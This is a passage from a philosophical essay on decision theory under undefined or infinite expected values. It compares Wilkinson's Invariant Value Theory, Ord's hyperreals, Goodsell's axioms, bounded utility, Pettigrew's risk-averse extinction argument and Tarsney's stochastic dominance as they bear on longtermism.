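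Squaring also leads to a strange ranking in Multifarious Changes. Suppose that if life survives, the size of the future exceeds v with probability 1/√v, for any v above 1. On option A, life is certain to survive, with a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of a bad one. On option B, life has a 40% chance of surviving, but if it does, the future has a seven in eight chance of being good.

Option A has r = 0.6 and l = 0.4, which gives 0.2/ε. Option B has r = 0.35 and l = 0.05, which gives 0.12/ε. A is therefore infinitely better under Invariant Value Theory. But if the size of the future had any upper limit, however high, B would be better under ordinary expected value theory, because its expected value would be 0.3 times the average size, compared with 0.2 times for A. I find this reversal harder to accept than the abstract violation of Independence, because an extension of expected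 value theory ought to preserve a ranking that holds at every finite limit.

Wilkinson replies that giving up Independence may be a feature of the theory rather than a flaw. An impossibility result in the 2024 paper shows that any theory satisfying Independence in full generality must violate at least one of several other conditions, which together seem just as plausible. But the result doesn't show that a theory must violate Independence to rank Aquila games.

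A simpler rule ranks them and satisfies Independence. We cut both options off at the same values, −n and n, and look at the difference between their expected values as n grows. For Aquila-type games, the leading term is the difference in (r − l)√n. The rule gives the right answers in the first four cases, a definite ranking in the fifth, and a preference for B over A. Mixing both options half and half with a third halves the difference at every n, so it never changes the ranking. By Wilkinson's result, the rule must violate one of the other conditions somewhere, and we would have to ask whether that is worse than violating Independence here.

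### Whether the order is arbitrary

The other objection Wilkinson discusses is that the choice of cutoffs is arbitrary. If we removed ε from the bottom of the symmetric game's distribution but only ε/2 from the top, its truncated value would be about 1/(4ε) instead of 0, and the game would count as infinitely good. In 2012, J. McKenzie Alexander raised much the same objection to cutoffs at equal values.

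Wilkinson answers that we should be indifferent between a sure value v and a gamble spread symmetrically around v. The only order of summation that always respects this indifference starts at the median and moves outwards in both directions at equal speed. This is a good reason to reject lopsided cutoffs, at least for someone who already finds expected value theory plausible.

However, Wilkinson's argument from symmetry doesn't give us a reason to prefer removing equal probabilities to every method based on equal values. Dropping values beyond n gives the wrong value for some symmetric gambles, such as the shifted St Petersburg mixture. But if we count every value above n as n and every value below −n as −n, the value of every symmetric gamble approaches its centre as n grows, and Independence still holds. This method and removing equal probabilities disagree about options A and B.

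*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) assigns numbers to such comparisons using the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers that includes many different infinite numbers. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the value ω, the hyperreal represented by the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the value 2ω. A St Petersburg game with doubled payoffs can then be worth twice as much as the original, whereas on the standard approach both have the same infinite value.

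This method is mainly used to distinguish between infinite values, but it also partly covers undefined ones. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on. Ord finds that the sum is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on a technical choice in how we construct the hyperreals, and he treats whether it is positive as indeterminate. But adding 7 to one term makes the sum exactly 7 larger whichever choice we make, so the method can rank two sums even when it can't determine whether either is positive.

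Ord's approach does better with the Aquila game. Ord replaces the integral's limits of minus infinity and infinity with −ω and ω. The expected value of an Aquila-type game is then about (r − l)√ω plus a finite amount, so the approach ranks options the same way as cutting both off at −n and n. It also faces the same question about arbitrariness, since limits of −ω and 2ω would make the symmetric game infinitely good.

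### Starting from axioms

Each of these theories is built by choosing a method of calculation and then checking whether its results are plausible. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) objects that such proposals may well be true, but that we can't reasonably treat them as basic principles of decision theory. Goodsell instead starts from axioms, keeps as much of classical decision theory as possible, and proves that the resulting theories are consistent.

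Consistency is a concern because natural principles can conflict when payoffs have no limit. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a result of this kind in 2009, and Meacham presents a simplified version. It starts with a St Petersburg game that has payoffs of 1, 2, 4 and so on. In a second game, Double or One, the player also tosses another coin, which doubles the payoff on heads and replaces it with 1 on tails. One or Double uses the same coin toss, but heads replaces the payoff with 1 and tails doubles it. All three games give the same probabilities to the same payoffs, so they should be equally good.

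Suppose that whenever two games are equally good, a gamble that pays the difference between them is worth 0. Then (Double or One) minus St Petersburg is worth 0, and so is St Petersburg minus (One or Double). These two gambles are therefore equally good, so the difference between them should also be worth 0, but it is exactly 1 however the coins land.

Meacham answers that Double or One minus St Petersburg is not equal in value to 0, because his theory can't rank it against 0. Two gambles that we can't rank against 0 needn't be equally good. Wilkinson can't give this answer, because the gamble's payoffs are symmetric about 1/2 and so Invariant Value Theory values it at 1/2. He has to accept that two games can be equally good even though a gamble on the difference between them is worth having.

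Goodsell's approach does reach undefined cases. It includes principles of symmetry, on which rescaling the value of every outcome should rescale the value of the gamble in the same way. Take Baker's Alternating St. Petersburg Game, in a version with payoffs of −2, 4, −8 and so on. If the first toss doesn't end the game, what remains is the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. Its value V must then satisfy

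V = ½(−2) + ½(−2V),

so V = −1/2, without any choice of order or cutoff. Together with orthodox axioms, the symmetry principles also give the Pasadena game its familiar value of ln 2. The same reasoning would put the symmetric Aquila game at 0, because exchanging its gains and losses leaves it unchanged.

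## The cost of risk neutrality and the case for giving it up

If the future resembles a Skewed Aquila game that leans towards the good, the theories that can rank Aquila games have the uncomfortable implication that any increase in the chance of reaching that future is better than any finite benefit in the present.

Suppose life survives with probability p, and a surviving future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad. The probability of a good future is then r = 0.6p, and that of a bad one is l = 0.4p. Under Invariant Value Theory, once a fraction ε of the probability is removed from each end, the prospect is worth about (r² − l²)/ε, or 0.2p²/ε. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.501 adds about 0.0002/ε, which is 200 when ε is one in a million and 200,000 when ε is one in a billion. A present benefit worth a million adds about a million whatever ε is, so the extra chance of survival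 is worth more once ε falls below 2 in 10 billion.

Cutting off at equal values gives the same result, but more slowly. If we count only futures worth between −n and n, the extra 0.001 adds about 0.0002√n, which also exceeds any fixed benefit once n is large enough. Wilkinson compares the difference between two such prospects to a St Petersburg game, and suspects that any faithful extension of expected value theory must rank this difference above every finite gain. Even if we give the model only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, which makes r and l a million times smaller, the lead still grows without limit as ε shrinks.

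If the skew is negative, so that bad futures have the 60% chance, raising p by 0.001 adds −0.0002/ε, and survival counts as infinitely worse than extinction. A split of 50.01% to 49.99% is enough to make survival infinitely better or infinitely worse, depending on which futures are more likely, although nobody can estimate the odds that precisely. Increasing the chance of good futures relative to bad ones remains infinitely valuable in both cases.

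### Two attitudes to the same result

In the December 2022 draft, Wilkinson presented this as support for "a much stronger conclusion than longtermism". He argued that the risk-neutral case for longtermism still held when expected values were undefined, and that the best long-term options were infinitely better than anything that helps only the present. In the 2026 text, he calls this ranking "perhaps surprising and counterintuitive". He still thinks it follows if the Skewed Aquila game describes our prospects, but calls its extension to other models without an expected value "only suggestive". A single correct model might give the future an ordinary expected value, or the plausible models together might produce a distribution that even Invariant Value Theory can't handle.

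The more cautious conclusion is better, but the first of these reasons is not very reassuring. Even a small credence in the cluster model gives the far future priority, unless some other model has even thicker tails.

People who accept the priority can say that it adds nothing to risk neutrality. If we put any sufficiently high limit on the size of the future, ordinary expected values already favour the extra 0.001 over a given present benefit.

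Others see this as a reason to reject the theory. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) discusses Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² lives. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing them is worth 10²² lives in expectation. Tarsney finds it intuitive that taking such a long shot is rational but optional, whereas expected value theory requires it. The Skewed Aquila game makes the requirement more extreme, because no number of present lives could outweigh the long shot.

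The extended theory also raises a problem for Wilkinson in particular, since part of what made undefined expected values absurd was that preventing a famine would be no better than causing one. Under that theory, deaths from the famine count only if the two options' far-future effects balance exactly. Almost any large action changes those effects a little, so the deaths would almost never determine which option is better.

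### Utility that flattens at both extremes

Someone can give up risk neutrality and keep Impartiality and Additivity. They still rank outcomes by total value, but rank gambles by expected utility, where utility is some function that rises with value. Wilkinson's 2022 draft gives the example of three outcomes with values 0, 1 and 2 and utilities 0, 99 and 100. A coin flip between values 0 and 2 has an expected utility of 50, so a sure value of 1, with a utility of 99, is better, even though both options have an expected value of 1.

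The utility function has to flatten in both directions to handle the Aquila game, so that extra value counts for less the better a future already is, and extra harm counts for less the worse it already is. If it flattens fast enough, the gains and the losses both have finite sums. Expected utility theory can then rank the options in all five of Wilkinson's test cases, and a large enough present benefit can outweigh a small change in the chance of survival.

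In the 2026 text, Wilkinson illustrates this with square-root utility, which doesn't flatten fast enough. For large v, the Aquila density is about a/v^(3/2), so utility times density is

√v × a/v^(3/2) = a/v.

The gains up to N therefore contribute about a × ln N, which grows without limit as N increases, and the losses grow in the same way. Square-root utility only turns the Aquila game into something like the Agnesi game. With a cube root, the product is a/v^(7/6), and all the gains beyond v = 1 total less than 6a. The 2022 draft used a fourth root, which also works, so the square root looks like a slip that doesn't affect the general point.

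However, a cube root can't handle every gamble. Suppose the Pasadena game paid (2ⁿ/n)³ instead of 2ⁿ/n, with gains and losses alternating as before. Cube-root utility turns these payoffs back into the original ones, so the expected utility is undefined. We can build such a game for any utility function with neither an upper nor a lower limit, because there is always an outcome with a large enough positive or negative utility for each payoff. A function with only one limit still allows games of infinite expected utility. If a function has both limits, the expected utility of every gamble lies between them, so bounded utility is the only version of this solution that works in general.

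Jan Sprenger and Remco Heesen defended bounded utility in 2011, partly in response to Easwaran's use of long-run averages. They argued that the standard framework doesn't justify pricing a game at its weak expectation. They also showed that agents with different bounded utility functions may disagree about the value of one Pasadena game, but that they come to agree about a game that pays the average of many plays as the number of plays grows. That average is very likely to be close to ln 2, and a bounded function limits how much the rare exceptions can matter. This explains why ln 2 seems like the right price, but it doesn't require anyone to pay ln 2 for a single play. The agreement doesn't extend to the Aquila game, whose averages never settle, but bounded utility still gives a single play of that game a definite value.

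### Wilkinson's objections

People who defend risk aversion usually appeal to an agent's own attitudes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species equally. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species, while at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Choosing the first seems reasonable, although its expected value is lower. Wilkinson objects that this kind of appeal can't support the utility function we need here, because morality would have to impose that function on everyone regardless of their attitudes.

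Morality imposes Impartiality even on people who care more about their neighbours, so it isn't a problem in itself if a requirement comes from outside a person's own preferences. The shape of the function is harder to defend. Take the bounded function v/(K + |v|), where K is a large amount of value. A certain future of −9K has utility −0.9. A gamble with an 89% chance of a future a billion times worse and an 11% chance of a future with value 0 has an expected utility just above −0.89, so the gamble ranks higher. Sheila's caution gives us no reason to take that gamble, and seems to count against it.

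Wilkinson's second objection, which he credits to Johanna Thoma, is that we should settle our attitude to risk by thinking about simple cases and then apply it to complicated ones. It seems wrong to choose an attitude because it makes the future easier to evaluate. In the 2022 draft, he added that choosing this way would make the correct decision theory depend on contingent facts about the world. A defender of bounded utility can reply by starting from the Pasadena game, a simple case that requires no cosmology. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that we need bounded utility, because Invariant Value Theory can also evaluate the game.

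The third objection is that there are powerful arguments for risk neutrality in ethics, such as John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem. One of its premises is that an option is better overall if it gives everyone better prospects. Suppose a million people can each have 4 units of wellbeing for certain, or all share one coin flip that gives everybody either 10 units or nothing. If each person's prospects are as good as their expected wellbeing, the coin flip is better for everyone. But cube-root utility applied to total wellbeing gives the sure option about 159 and the coin flip about 108, so it ranks the sure option higher even though that option is worse for everyone.

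This is a serious drawback, but Wilkinson can't use the theorem without qualification, because Harsanyi also assumes that the overall ranking satisfies Independence, which Invariant Value Theory violates. The theorem therefore supports risk neutrality where expected values exist, but gives much less support to any particular way of extending risk neutrality to cases where they don't.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues for risk neutrality by considering each decision as part of a larger series. Zhao claims that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer that we maximise expected value throughout the series. This argument is persuasive when good and bad luck tend to even out, but they don't in repeated Aquila games.

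### Risk aversion and extinction

Risk aversion can also favour extinction. Pettigrew uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. We start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by R(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well. Risk neutrality is R(x) = x, and Pettigrew's example of moderate risk aversion is R(x) = x^1.5. With that function, Sheila would value an even chance of 100 birds at about 35 birds for certain.

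Pettigrew's model has four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows the weights under R(x) = x^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 0.99 | About 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | About 0.015 |
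| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Under ordinary expected value, the long happy future outweighs the long miserable one by 100 to 1, and a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion happy years. But with the risk-averse weights, the miserable future outweighs the happy one by almost 5 to 1. Donating to hasten a painless extinction then ranks first, doing nothing second, and donating to prevent extinction last.

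This ranking holds under large changes to the probability of extinction and to the effect of a donation. But with R(x) = x^1.5, it reverses if art, science and other goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable without making the miserable one worse. It can also reverse if both charities spend some of their money on making good futures more likely than bad ones. Pettigrew doesn't conclude that we should hasten extinction, and leaves open whether the argument instead refutes the longtermist's account of value or consequentialism itself.

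Applying Buchak's formula to the Aquila game with R(x) = x^1.5 still gives an undefined result, because the gains and losses both have infinite sums. An exponent above 2 makes matters worse, because the gains then have a finite sum but the losses don't, so survival counts as infinitely bad even if good futures are a million times more likely than bad ones. Wilkinson notes that we could avoid this by evaluating gains and losses separately and weighting the losses in reverse, but that Buchak's followers may find the change ad hoc.

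A utility function that flattens equally for gains and losses doesn't have this problem, because it values a positively skewed future above extinction. So Pettigrew's result counts against giving extra weight to bad outcomes, not against every departure from risk neutrality. But risk sensitivity is still awkward to defend, since ordinary caution supports the extra weight and not the flattening of losses.

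Pettigrew also argues that even a risk-neutral donor may have to act cautiously on behalf of others. Suppose eight roped climbers could continue to a summit at the risk of serious injury, and three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks their leader should descend, because when a choice might harm people, we should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), a reply in *The Monist*, disputes that we must take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. It also points out that our choices affect which future people exist, which makes it unclear whose attitudes we should consult. The analogy between the climbers and extinction is weakest on this point, because the climbers exist whatever their leader decides.

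### Ranking by stochastic dominance

Tarsney proposes a rule that doesn't require expected values or any particular attitude to risk. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the second ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. Almost everyone agrees that we shouldn't choose a dominated option. Tarsney adds that we may choose any option that no available alternative dominates.

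This gives plausible verdicts on the Pasadena game. Neither the game nor a sure payoff of 100 dominates the other, so we may choose either. If the Altadena game is also available, it dominates the Pasadena game, so we may no longer choose the Pasadena game, but we may still take the 100. We may also refuse to give up a fixed prize for the St Petersburg game.

Tarsney's main result is that uncertainty about value we can't affect makes this permissive rule much stricter about attitudes to risk. Suppose Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates. Now suppose a box will also add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 10,000.

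For any target, the sure 100 years get Methuselah there if the box leaves him less than 100 years short. The gamble has a one-in-ten chance of getting him there if the box leaves him less than 1,500 years short. The box's distribution is nearly flat over such small distances, so a shortfall under 1,500 years is about 15 times as likely as one under 100 years. This makes the gamble about 1.5 times as likely as the sure years to make up the shortfall. The gamble therefore gives a better chance of reaching each target, and Methuselah should take it.

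Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about total value faces similar uncertainty, because we don't know how much value the rest of the universe contains. But we needn't accept every long shot. If the middle half of our probability distribution over that background value spans a billion lives, saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching some levels of total value by roughly one in a billion. A gamble with a much smaller chance of success can't raise the chance of reaching those levels by as much, however large its prize, so we may decline it.

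Tarsney's model of the background can lack an expected value. On one prior that he takes from cosmologists, the probability density of a finite universe's volume V falls as V^(−5/3), so the expected volume is infinite. If life in such a universe may be good or bad on average, whatever the universe's size, the expected total value is undefined. One option can still stochastically dominate another against this background.

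It can also settle some of Wilkinson's test cases. Saving the child dominates doing nothing, and campaigning dominates not campaigning. But it can't settle whether we should reduce the risk of extinction. Survival raises the chance of extremely bad futures as well as extremely good ones, so it doesn't dominate extinction even if the good futures are a thousand times more likely.

Adding independent background uncertainty with the kinds of tail discussed here doesn't change this. If a level is low enough, a terrible future can pull the total below it from almost any starting point. A good future can lift the total back above that level only if the rest of the universe is already about that bad, which is very unlikely.

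The gap also affects choices that seem to have nothing to do with extinction. If preventing a famine makes humanity's survival even slightly more likely, it also makes an extremely bad future slightly more likely. Preventing the famine then no longer dominates doing nothing, and Tarsney's rule permits us to let it happen.
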